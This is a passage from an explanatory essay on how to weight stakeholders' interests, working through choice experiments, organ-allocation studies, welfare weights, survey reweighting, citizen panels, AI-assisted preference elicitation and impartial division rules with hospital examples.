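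Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality between recipient organisations with the Gini index, which is 0 if all of them get the same number of donations and 100 if one gets everything. It fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42 under the algorithm. Under the algorithm, the typical recipient was also in a poorer area, and the median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These are good results for a simulation, but the researchers compared the algorithm only with dispatchers and random choice, not with the same 23 models under other weights, so equal votes might have shared out the food just as well.

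## Inferring weights from choices between cases

People can usually say which of two schedules they would pick, even if they can't say whether patients should count twice as much as clinicians. In a choice experiment, researchers collect many such choices and estimate the weights that best explain them. Market researchers have long used this approach to predict what people will buy, and Cooke (2005), in *Stakeholder Preference Elicitation*, proposed using it to measure stakeholders' preferences about policies.

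The hospital would go through four steps:

1. Describe pairs of schedules that differ in how much each party gains or loses.
2. Ask people to choose one schedule from each pair.
3. Fit a random-utility model, which assumes that people pick the schedule they value more, apart from some random variation in their judgement.
4. Read the weights off the model's coefficients.

### From percentages to a ratio

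Suppose the hospital asks two questions. In the first, schedule X gives patients an extra 0.2 of utility and schedule Y gives clinicians an extra 0.2, and 73% of people choose X. In the second, X is the same but Y gives clinicians an extra 0.5, and only 38% choose X. The most common random-utility model, the logit, assumes that

ln(share choosing X / share choosing Y) = b_P × patients' gain under X − b_C × clinicians' gain under Y,

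where ln is the natural logarithm and b_P and b_C are the coefficients for patients and clinicians. The left side is ln(73/27) = 0.99 for the first question and ln(38/62) = −0.49 for the second, so

0.2 × b_P − 0.2 × b_C = 0.99

0.2 × b_P − 0.5 × b_C = −0.49.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.3 × b_C = 1.48. The clinicians' coefficient is therefore about 4.9 and the patients' about 9.9, so a patient's gain counts twice as much as an equal gain for a clinician. If these were the only two parties, the weights would be 2/3 for patients and 1/3 for clinicians.

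The 73 to 27 split in the first question isn't the ratio between the weights, because it also depends on how much people's judgements vary. If people answered more consistently, both coefficients might double. Then 88% would choose X in the first question, or about 7 to 1, but the ratio between the weights would still be 2. To estimate that ratio, the hospital has to vary the size of the gains as well as who receives them.

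With four parties, each schedule would change all four utilities, and a computer would estimate four coefficients. If these were 10, 5, 3 and 2, dividing each by their total would give weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, the same as the board member reached by swing weighting. In practice, people would probably see days of waiting and evenings of work instead of utilities. Each coefficient would then combine how much a day or an evening matters to a party with how much the party itself matters.

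A coefficient can also be negative, which is one reason Cooke doesn't treat coefficients as weights. If the insurer's coefficient were negative, people would be choosing schedules that leave the insurer worse off. They might dislike insurers, or they might take high spending as a sign of good care. The hospital would need to find out which explanation is right before deciding what weight to give the insurer.

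Other random-utility models make different assumptions about the variation. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score p and sets the chance that option i beats option j at p_i/(p_i + p_j). Cooke points out that this treats every answer as a separate coin toss, which is odd for someone who always prefers Bach to Mozart. That assumption makes more sense if each answer comes from a randomly chosen person, but then the model doesn't account for one person giving many of the answers.

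Thurstone's model draws each person's value for an option from a bell curve around a shared average. The version Cooke uses puts people on one scale by setting the same two options to 0 and 1 for everyone, which is another way of assuming that a gain is equally large for different people.

### Who should get a kidney

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm finds the swaps, often using priorities that a committee has set ad hoc. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to infer the priorities from the public's choices instead.

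The researchers first asked 100 online workers to name characteristics that a kidney policy ought to consider and others that it ought to ignore. Age was named 80 times to consider and 10 times to ignore, though the instructions had given age as an example. Behaviour that affects health, such as drug use, was named 53 times to consider and 5 times to ignore, and unrelated health problems 44 times to consider and 9 times to ignore. Most people did not find race acceptable to consider.

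The researchers then made up eight patients by combining two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis) and two states of health (either no other major problems or skin cancer in remission). Another 289 people saw all 28 possible pairs and chose which patient in each pair should get the only kidney.

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94% of comparisons and had a Bradley–Terry score of 1. An otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission won 77% and scored 0.24. The 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission won 6% and scored 0.003. If these scores were weights, the first patient would count more than four times as much as the second and about 360 times as much as the third.

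Freedman and colleagues warn against reading the scores as measures of how strong each patient's claim is, because a high score only means that people rarely chose anyone else. If everyone thought that a 30-year-old had a slightly stronger claim than a 31-year-old, the 30-year-old would win every time. The researchers also never asked anyone to choose between groups of different sizes, such as two patients of one type and three of another. They therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the scores to choose among the ways of reaching that number.

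In simulations, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. The rate was similar for all eight types of patient until the scores were used, when patients of the highest-scoring type found a match nearly twice as often as those of the lowest-scoring type. The scores mostly affected patients whose blood types made them hard to match.

The researchers also tried evenly spaced scores from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, and the results barely changed. Only the order seems to matter for breaking ties. A weighted sum is more sensitive to the exact values, since the board member's four sets of weights ranked the hospital's parties in the same order but led to different policies.

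### What a heart-transplant system should achieve

Someone who gives a kidney to a 30-year-old rather than an older patient may think that young people deserve priority, or may expect the younger patient to live longer with it. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* argues that questions about individual patients therefore confuse means with ends. In its study, people instead compared the results of whole allocation systems, and a program chose each question based on their earlier answers. Twenty-six people finished, answering about 40 questions each, and another 22 quit after an average of about eight.

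| Goal | Average weight | Range scaled from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 5 to 22 years |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 50% to 100% |
| Transplants within a year of listing | 0.12 | 40% to 100% |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 | 20% to 80% |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged areas | 0.09 | 20% to 80% |
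| Distance each heart travels | 0.04 | 1,000 to 0 miles |

These are criterion weights, although two of the goals each protect a particular group of patients. The weights depend on the ranges in the last column. For a person with these weights, one more year of life per heart is worth 0.37/17, or about 0.022. One more percentage point on the transplant rate for disadvantaged areas is worth 0.09/60, or 0.0015, so a year is worth about 15 points. If the scale for years of life had run only from 5 to 13.5, the same person's weight on that goal would have been 0.23, and survival on the waiting list would have had the largest weight, at 0.34.

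The researchers averaged the 26 lists of weights, which has the same effect as adding up everyone's utilities. The result depends on how the lists are scaled. In the earlier example, one stakeholder cares only about the first of two goals and another cares equally about both. Their average weights are 0.75 and 0.25 if each list is scaled to add up to 1. If each list is scaled so that the squares of its weights add up to 1, as in the study, the averages are 0.71 and 0.29 after being rescaled to add up to 1.

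A policy that loses 3 units on the first goal and gains 8 on the second is then bad under the first rule and good under the second rule. The stakeholders' answers don't show which rule is right. Averaging can also give too little weight to people with unusual priorities. WeBuildAI had each participant's model vote separately instead of averaging the models.

The respondents came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates. Their answers show how much they think different patients' interests should count, and people waiting for a heart might disagree. Someone still has to decide who answers and how much each answer counts. Suppose patients' answers to the hospital's questions imply weights of 0.75 for patients and 0.25 for clinicians, while clinicians' answers imply 0.5 for each. If the hospital averages the weights across respondents, patients get a weight of 0.725 when nine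 in ten respondents are patients and 0.625 when half are.

Each person's weights predicted 80% of their answers to ten further questions, excluding pairs they found too close to call. Language models that also read people's written explanations did no better. The researchers then trained an allocation policy on the average weights and tested it in a simulation of April to December 2019. The policy achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US rules.

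However, a simple policy that gave each heart to whoever would gain the most years of life reached 92% without using the weights. The two policies differed most in the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged areas, which was 66% with the weights and 61% without them.

### How much a dollar counts for rich and poor

In economics, a welfare weight is the value of an extra dollar to one person relative to another. Capozza and Srinivasan (2024), in *Who Should Get Money?*, measured welfare weights by varying the amounts at stake, so the answers show how much more one person counts than another. About 4,000 Americans made choices about pairs of people with different after-tax incomes. In the main version, one option took $500 from the richer person and gave it to the poorer one. The other took one amount and gave a different amount. The choices had real stakes for most participants, because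 the researchers would carry out one picked at random.

Suppose someone is indifferent between moving $500 from a richer person to a poorer one and taking $1,375 from the richer person to give the poorer one $625. The second option gives the poorer person $125 more and costs the richer one $875 more, so a dollar for the richer person counts 125/875, or one seventh, as much as a dollar for the poorer one.

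On average, people gave someone with twice another person's income 0.66 times that person's weight, so they would take about $1.50 from the richer person to give $1 to the poorer one. About 65% gave poorer people more weight. Republicans and people with above-median incomes favoured the poor less strongly than others did.

A weight on dollars can reflect both that a dollar may do more good for a poorer person and that people may want to favour whoever is worse off. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, avoided the first by asking about life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. They told 2,068 UK adults that raising someone from 2 to 3 was worth 100, and asked what other one-point rises were worth. The median answer for a rise from 9 to 10 was 49. The method assumes that a point means roughly the same to different people, which the researchers admit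 is "surely not perfect".

The form of the question greatly affects the weights people give. Layard and Oparina asked people to state directly how much each rise in life satisfaction was worth, whereas another 2026 study, which they cite, had 300 UK adults choose between gambles over life satisfaction. With the value of a rise from 2 to 4 set at 100, a rise from 8 to 10 was worth more than 50 in Layard and Oparina's survey, but between 2 and about 13 in the gamble study, depending on how the researchers combined the answers.

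Surveys about income also produce widely varying weights. Researchers often assume that a person's weight is proportional to income raised to the power −α, so a higher α favours the poor more. Layard and Oparina report that α is usually between 0.1 and 0.5 when people judge transfers from one person to another, but between 1 and over 3 when they compare whole imaginary societies. Someone with four times another person's income gets 1/2 of that person's weight if α is 0.5, and 1/64 if α is 3. A designer who borrows a published welfare weight needs to know which kind of question produced it.

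### Weights implied by existing policy

When a government sets taxes, it trades off rich people's money against poor people's. The inverse-optimum method assumes that the government chose the best policy by its own standards, and works out which weights would make that true. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) traces the approach to a 1977 paper by Christiansen, who applied it to income tax.

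Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, estimated from 2012 US tax returns that giving low earners an extra dollar through the tax system cost the government about $1.15, because people adjusted their earnings to get a larger tax credit. Giving high earners an extra dollar by cutting their tax rates cost only about $0.65, because they then earned more and paid tax on it. Taking $1 from low earners would therefore save the government $1.15, enough to give high earners about $1.77 (1.15/0.65). If the government thinks its current taxes are best, it must value $1 for low earners as much as $1.77 for high earners, since otherwise it could do better by moving money from one group to the other.

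The hospital could examine its own past decisions in a similar way. If it chose policy B over A, then 0.4 times the patients' weight must have been less than 0.3 times the clinicians' plus 0.5 times the managers' plus 0.1 times the insurer's. Many sets of weights satisfy this condition, but a few hundred decisions would narrow them down.

The main objection is that past decisions reflect the power and prejudices of whoever made them. Capozza and Srinivasan point out that lobbying can influence taxes, that policy may not keep up with public opinion, and that the method sometimes produces negative weights. They found that the public's weights favoured the poor three to six times as strongly as those implied by income tax. In the hospital, the inverse method could make discrimination look like a considered choice. If it were applied to the scheduling software that Shanklin and colleagues studied,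 it would presumably produce a lower weight for an hour of a Black patient's time, and adopting that weight would continue the unfairness.

In Hendren's reply, the weights measure what it costs to move money between income groups through taxes, so using them doesn't require approving of the government's choices. Suppose a project gives the poor $1 and costs the rich $1.50. Giving the poor the same $1 through taxes would cost the rich $1.77, so the project is cheaper. This is a good defence of the weights as prices, but it doesn't show whose interests ought to count for more. It also depends on being able to compensate people with money. The hospital can pay clinicians for evening shifts, but it can't easily compensate a patient for a late diagnosis.

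Inferred weights are also useful for checking a policy. A hospital could publish the weights its past decisions imply and ask whether anyone would defend them.

### When the answers mislead

Surveys can pass on prejudice too. Asking people which characteristics are acceptable to use, as Freedman and colleagues did, removes those that people openly reject, but other characteristics can act as proxies for them. People who would never rank patients by race might accept giving lower priority to patients who have missed appointments, which in the United States would disadvantage Black patients. The hospital should check how the inferred weights affect groups that its questions didn't mention.

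Answers can also change from one occasion to the next. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) studied choices about who should get a kidney and found enough instability to warn that AI tools built on such answers could depart from people's values. One simple check is to ask some questions twice. Another is to look for loops, where someone prefers the first patient to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. In Cooke's invented example, ten people compare six cars, and four of them have so many loops that they could have been answering at random.

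Cooke suggests the analysts might question those four again. Dropping them would be quicker, but it would change whose views count. In Layard and Oparina's survey, 21% of people said the questions made no sense to them at all. As a group, they showed no preference for helping the least satisfied, while people who understood the questions well showed a stronger preference than the full sample.

Invented cases leave out facts that people would want to know. The kidney survey didn't give the prognosis for someone with skin cancer in remission, and every patient was either 30 or 70. In the heart study, the program generated combinations of results that may be impossible for any real policy to achieve. People may answer such questions sincerely and still change their minds when they face a real case.

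A model that predicts people's choices well may still rely on factors they would reject as reasons. The shelter director in Pittsburgh kept his own rule although the trained model predicted his choices better. Capozza and Srinivasan see an advantage in not needing to know people's reasons. One person may favour the poor because a dollar helps them more, and another because poor people are more likely to have had a disadvantaged childhood, yet both can give the same weights. The difference in their reasons doesn't matter for a tax that depends only on income.

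An AI system will meet cases where it does. If the hospital's assistant gave priority to patients with low incomes, it would favour a medical student who earns very little but comes from a wealthy family. The first person might accept that, but the second would probably object.

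## Taking weights from representative samples and citizen panels

A hospital can count every person equally and make sure that the people it hears from resemble the people it serves. It then doesn't need to ask anyone how much each party should count. Pollsters get this resemblance by weighting the answers they receive, while organisers of citizens' assemblies choose members by lot. Each respondent still has a weight, but it comes from population figures.

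If the hospital does this for everyone in the example, patients get 0.9 of the weight, as in the earlier head count. Sampling each party separately would correct imbalances among patients or among clinicians, but the hospital would still need another way to weigh patients against clinicians.

### Correcting a lopsided survey

Suppose 200 patients answer a survey about evening clinics. Pensioners are 25% of the hospital's patients but 60% of the respondents, perhaps because staff handed out the forms on Tuesday mornings. Each respondent's survey weight is

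weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample.

| | Share of patients | Share of sample | Respondents | Survey weight | Prefer policy A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioners | 25% | 60% | 120 | 0.417 | 36 (30%) |
| Younger patients | 75% | 40% | 80 | 1.875 | 64 (80%) |

Before weighting, 100 of the 200 respondents (50%) prefer A. After weighting, support for A is (36 × 0.417 + 64 × 1.875)/200, or 67.5%.

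The correction makes the result less precise, because 80 people now supply three quarters of it. Pollsters measure the loss with the effective sample size:

(sum of w)² / sum of w².

The effective sample size here is 200²/302, or about 132. The weighted survey is roughly as precise as a sample of 132 that needed no weighting, and its margin of error grows from about 7 points to 8.5. If only 10 of the 200 respondents were younger patients, each would have a weight of 15, and the effective sample size would fall to about 18. If one of those 10 changed their mind, the result would move by 7.5 points.

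A pollster may also deliberately include extra people from a small group. When Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, cut one survey from 8,512 respondents to 6,700 to save money, it kept every non-Hispanic Asian adult. It then adjusted the weights so that the sample matched the population. This gave more precise results for Asian Americans without giving them more influence on the national figures.

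Weighting assumes that the younger patients who answered are like those who didn't. But someone who can fill in a form on a Tuesday morning may work nights or be out of work, and a weight of 1.875 makes that person's answers also count for commuters who never saw the form. If no younger patients had answered, the hospital would have no answers from them to weight.

### Choosing a panel by lot

Selection by lot, or sortition, balances the makeup of a panel before anyone answers. The organisers gather a pool of volunteers, set quotas for traits such as age and gender, and pick at random from the possible panels that meet the quotas. Members of a citizens' assembly then usually hear evidence and discuss it, which is hard to arrange for thousands of survey respondents. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a randomly selected council of 100 people to choose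 constitutions for AI models.

Suppose the hospital draws a panel of 20 by lottery from the same 200 patients, with 5 places for pensioners and 15 for younger patients. A pensioner's chance of selection is 5/120, or about 4%, and a younger patient's is 15/80, or about 19%. The younger patient's chance is 4.5 times the pensioner's, which is also the ratio between their survey weights. Averaged over many draws, the lottery would therefore give each person the same influence as the weighted survey.

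The quota guarantees a balance of ages, but the balance of opinions in any single draw still depends on chance. Of the 80 younger patients in the pool, 64 prefer A, but in about 4% of draws fewer than 10 of the 15 selected would prefer it.

Many different lotteries can meet quotas for several traits at once, but some would give certain volunteers almost no chance of selection. A procedure called LEXIMIN makes the smallest chance as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. It also gives two volunteers with the same recorded traits the same chance.

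### Training a model on a panel's answers

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) used LEXIMIN to decide whose feedback should train a language model. The data came from PRISM, a public dataset in which people from several countries rated chatbot answers and gave their demographic details. The quotas matched US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, with a tolerance of 10% either way. The pool of 1,394 people could supply a panel of at most 145 members.

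The researchers tried two schemes. For the hard panel, they drew one panel and trained only on its members' judgements, so each member had a weight of 1/145 and everyone else had none. For the soft panel, they kept all 1,394 people and weighted each by their chance of being selected for a panel. Both schemes first averaged each person's judgements, however many that person supplied.

The two schemes have the same aim on average. Write π_i for person i's chance of selection and L_i for how badly the model fits that person's judgements. Training on a hard panel minimises the average of L_i over its 145 members. Averaged over all possible draws, that quantity is

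(1/145) × sum of π_i × L_i over all 1,394 people,

which is exactly what training on the soft panel minimises.

Sana and colleagues compared five versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 75 principles for chatbots that a sample of about 1,000 Americans had produced in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each principle and ranked the five models' answers to each question five times. The table shows the average Borda points, from 0 for last place to 4 for first.

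| Training data | People | Comparisons | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None | – | – | 1.49 |

In head-to-head comparisons, the hard panel's model beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time, and the soft panel's model beat it 52.0% of the time. The ranking was the same with two smaller Llama models.

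It is puzzling that the hard panel did better than the soft panel. If better representation were the reason, the soft panel should have done about as well, since it aims for the same representation on average and has ten times as much data. The researchers drew only one hard panel, so they may have been lucky. Repetition may also have played a part, because every model had the same number of training steps, which meant about 20 passes through the hard panel's data but only two through the full dataset. When the researchers shortened the training on the two small datasets, the models' ranking stayed the same and the gaps shrank a little. The comparison didn't include a model trained on 145 people picked without quotas, which would have helped to separate representation from these other explanations.

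The hard panel also had fewer Americans than its quotas suggest. Of its 145 members, 56 were in the United States and 27 were in the United Kingdom. If quotas don't include nationality, an older person in Britain can fill a place meant for an older American.

The soft panel's gain is better evidence for reweighting because it doesn't depend on one draw, but it is small. Part of the gain may come from averaging each person's judgements first, which the unweighted training didn't do.

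### How AI developers have counted the public

The 75 principles came from an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 US adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but the survey company couldn't balance it by race. Screening questions also removed people who weren't familiar with generative AI.

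Everyone could vote, and software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. Each statement's score was the share who agreed in one group multiplied by the share who agreed in the other. The researchers chose the rules using these scores rather than overall support. Suppose 80% of participants are in the first group. One statement has the support of 90% of the first group and 50% of the second, and another has the support of 70% of each group. The first statement has more overall support, 82% to 70%, but the second has the higher score, 0.49 to 0.45.

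This rule protects the smaller group from being outvoted. If nobody in one group agrees with a statement, it scores zero, however popular it is in the other group. So the rule is closer to equal weight per group than to equal weight per person, and it resembles the FSC's requirement of a majority in every chamber.

The researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723, which requires about 85% agreement in both groups. They chose that cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They also merged similar statements so that an idea wouldn't gain influence just because many people had submitted it. They considered using the scores as weights during training but decided against it, so a statement that scored 0.96 had no advantage over one that scored 0.73.

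Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two did equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions. It matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, by two or three points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion. People's political opinions are therefore a poor guide to how they want a chatbot to handle politics.

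OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries about the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes, then adopted, postponed or rejected them after an internal review in which the participants' views had no fixed weight.

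About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's population, and all of them had to read English. OpenAI does not describe any reweighting. To represent the world, the survey formula would give each US participant a weight of about 0.13, but weighting could not add people who don't read English. People who reviewed 20 prompts also supplied four times as many rankings as those who reviewed 5.

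The same survey collected information about how strongly people felt. As Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, explain, participants also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write criteria of their own. If an answer meets a criterion, it earns

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4).

A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average scores 5 × 2 = 10 points. A criterion that one person writes and rates at 10 also scores 10, because nobody else saw it. The formula gives much more weight to strength of feeling than to the number of raters, so someone who writes several criteria and rates them all at 10 can have far more influence than someone who only rates the criteria provided. If half the raters give a criterion 10 and the other half give it −10, it scores zero, the same as a criterion that nobody cares about.

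Hitzig and colleagues don't claim that this is the best formula. They also made a shorter list of up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt, which they say often reflects the dominant views among participants. Both versions correctly predicted a person's preference between two new answers a little over 60% of the time.

### Giving influence to values that others find wiser

People can have an equal say and still give some views more influence than others. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) tested a way to do this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive prompts, including a request for advice about abortion.

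Each participant first told a chatbot what they would pay attention to in that situation, and the chatbot turned the answers into a short written value. One such value was helping the person make her own choice without imposing an agenda. Participants then saw pairs of values and judged which was wiser for the situation. One value counts as wiser than another if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second, for instance because the first already covers what mattered in the second. The combined judgements form a "moral graph", in which each value links to those that people found wiser.

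Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest without anyone having to decide in advance who was an expert. By contrast, participants in the Pittsburgh project gave the charity's staff extra votes because of their role. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that averaging would have favoured middling values over the wisest ones.

About 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if others hadn't voted their own value the wisest. That is encouraging for such divisive subjects, but the result depends on what other participants can recognise as wise. If a value makes sense only to people who have lived through a situation, it may lose most of its comparisons. The researchers did not train a model on the graph, so the trial can't show how these values would affect a chatbot's answers.

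### AI stand-ins for people

Surveys and panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried replacing the respondents with AI. In 2026, Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* compared people's answers to three Pew surveys with those of AI "digital twins". Each twin was Claude Opus 4.6 given one real respondent's profile, including past votes and answers to 71 earlier questions. Pew gave each twin the same survey weight as the person it was based on.

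The twins' results differed from the real ones by an average of 12.4 percentage points overall, 16.1 points for Republicans and 15.1 for Black adults. Many of the errors reflected stereotypes. Among Hispanic adults, 97% of the twins said they were likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 42% of the real people. Among Democrats, 86% of the twins thought it was bad for the country that some people have a billion dollars, compared with 45% of the real people.

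Correct weights can't fix this kind of error. If digital twins showed 100% support for A among the hospital's younger patients instead of the actual 80%, the weighted result would rise from 67.5% to 82.5%. Pew ran the model with little reasoning and asked mostly about politics, so errors might be smaller with newer models or other subjects. A hospital could check for such errors by surveying some real patients from each group, especially the groups it finds hardest to reach.

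AI agents can also represent people who have said what they want. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that interview a person and then argue for that person's views in discussions with other agents. In 5,947 discussions on behalf of simulated people, the agents divided a budget among four priorities. The researchers measured each person's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one that person wanted. The match is 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets, in percentage points, so someone who wants a 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent split gets a match of 80 if the group settles on 25 percent for each.

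Each person had one agent, but some people had more influence than others. People got closer to the budget they wanted if they told their agent to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their preferences in numbers. Stating the numbers plainly worked better than exaggerating them. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, and agents that ran on Mistral Large had less. Telling an agent to use logic instead of personal stories made no clear difference.

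In a separate experiment, 746 real people tried three ways of taking part. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. They found being represented by an agent about as fair as taking part directly. Most said their agent had represented them accurately, though one participant felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

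People who have AI agents speak for them can feel fairly represented and still have less influence than others, because they can't easily tell what longer or blunter instructions would have achieved. A hospital that used such agents would need to give everyone the same model and word limit, and vary the speaking order. Otherwise, patients who are good at instructing an AI would have a larger implicit weight.

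### What counting people equally leaves out

Before recruiting a representative sample or citizen panel, someone has to choose the population it should represent. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) describes several possible publics for feedback on AI, including people who use it, people who take part in paid studies and anyone who wants to report a problem. The choice can change the results. At a workshop Dai organised, one speaker showed polls in which Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

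The hospital faces the same problem. A survey that perfectly matches its patient list leaves out people who gave up trying to book because they couldn't come during the day. They may have the most to gain from evening clinics, but their preferences get no weight.

Small groups can be outvoted even when the sample includes them. Suppose that moving more appointments to the evening would slightly help 8,910 of the 9,000 patients, by 0.005 of utility each. The other 90 depend on patient transport that runs only in the daytime, and each would lose 0.6. The gains add up to about 45 and the losses to 54, so the change would do more harm than good, although 99% of patients would vote for it.

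A representative sample of 1,000 patients would include about 10 of the 90, too few to learn much about them, and a panel of 20 would probably include none. Larger surveys help. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports that Anthropic's first survey of the general public had 51,993 respondents, so a group that made up 1% of them would have about 520 members. The hospital could also interview all 90 patients, but once it applied the survey weights, their answers would still make up only 1% of the result.

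Quotas for age, gender and education don't control how many panel members depend on patient transport. The organisers could add a quota for these patients, and could even reserve a quarter of the panel for them, but they would then have to justify that share just as they would a stakeholder weight of 1/4.

Alternatively, the hospital could ask each of these patients how much they would lose and weight their interests accordingly. The 90 patients would then know that reporting a larger loss would give their interests more weight.

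## Getting honest weights from people with a stake in the result

The people who know a hospital's parties well enough to weigh them usually belong to one of them, so they have a reason to exaggerate. The hospital could ask an outsider, but outsiders know less. *Fairness and efficiency in a subjective claims problem*, which discusses municipalities that pool their land and water rights, notes that an external arbitrator is typically less able than the partners to judge what each has contributed.

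The hospital can keep interested parties involved without rewarding them for exaggerating in two main ways. It can ask each party to judge only the others, or it can let people propose weights for everyone, themselves included, and combine the proposals by an incentive-compatible rule, under which nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their view.

### Judging only the others

De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008), in *Impartial division of a dollar*, studied how to share a sum of money when people disagree about who deserves what. The dollar can equally well stand for a total weight of 1. Each party states how much the others deserve relative to one another and makes no statement about itself. Ideally, the rule that turns these reports into shares would have three properties:

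- It is impartial if no party's report affects that party's own share.
- It is consensual if, whenever some division agrees with all the reports, the rule chooses that division.
- It is exact if the shares always add up to 1.

Their basic formula gives party i the share

f_i = 1 / (1 + sum of R_ji over all other parties j),

where R_ji is the ratio of j's share to i's, combined from the reports of everyone except i and j. If all the reports fit weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, the other parties deserve 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 times as much as patients. The patients' share is then 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.5, as it should be.

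Suppose the hospital's parties disagree. Each row below shows how one party rates the other three.

| Judge | Patients | Clinicians | Managers | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | – | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Clinicians | 8 | – | 2 | 1 |
| Managers | 2 | 2 | – | 1 |
| Insurer | 4 | 1 | 1 | – |

Managers think clinicians deserve as much as patients, while the insurer thinks they deserve a quarter as much. One way to combine the two ratios is to take their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is 1/2. The same calculation gives 1/4 each for managers and the insurer, relative to patients. The patients' share is therefore 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 0.5. Clinicians get 0.222, managers 0.154 and the insurer 0.111, so the four shares total 0.987.

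The four weights add up to 0.987. A weighted sum ranks policies by the ratios between the weights, so using these four numbers has the same effect as dividing each by 0.987 to make them add up to 1. That total depends on everyone's reports, including a party's own, so a party's report can affect its own effective weight, and the rule is no longer impartial in practice. If the hospital were sharing out money instead, the missing 0.013 would only be a small waste.

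De Clippel and colleagues make the shares add up to 1 by splitting the total into four equal parts and naming a different party as the residual claimant for each. They ignore that party's report, divide the part among the other three using the formula, and give the residual claimant whatever is left. When the insurer is the residual claimant, for example, only the managers' report compares clinicians with patients, so that ratio becomes 1 and the patients' share is 1/(1 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 0.4. The table shows the fraction of each part that each party receives.

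| Residual claimant | Patients | Clinicians | Managers | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.513 | 0.222 | 0.154 | 0.111 |
| Clinicians | 0.444 | 0.259 | 0.154 | 0.143 |
| Managers | 0.615 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.077 |
| Insurer | 0.400 | 0.286 | 0.154 | 0.160 |
| **Average** | **0.493** | **0.230** | **0.154** | **0.123** |

The averages are the final weights, and with them policy A wins by about 0.04. The insurer can't change its own weight of 0.123 by reporting differently. In three of the rows its share depends only on the others' reports about it, and in the fourth the procedure ignores its report.

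### Why three parties are too few

The method needs at least four parties. With only three, one party is left to judge each pair, and no rule can be impartial, consensual and exact.

The proof starts with any three reports, however much they conflict. Some replacement for the patients' report would make all three agree, and the consensual property would then fix the patients' share. Impartiality means that replacing the patients' report can't change their share, so they must get the same share under the original reports. The same argument fixes the clinicians' and managers' shares, and the three shares add up to 1 only when the original reports agree.

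For example, suppose patients think clinicians deserve twice as much as managers, clinicians think managers deserve twice as much as patients, and managers think patients deserve twice as much as clinicians. Each party's share is 1/(1 + 2 + 1/2) = 2/7, so 1/7 of the weight is unassigned. Scaling the shares up to sum to 1 gives each party 1/3, but it also lets a party gain by misreporting. If patients now claim that clinicians deserve ten times as much as managers, the managers' unscaled share falls from 0.29 to 0.09, while the clinicians' rises only from 0.29 to 0.32. The patients' unscaled share stays the same but the total shrinks, so their scaled weight rises to 0.41.

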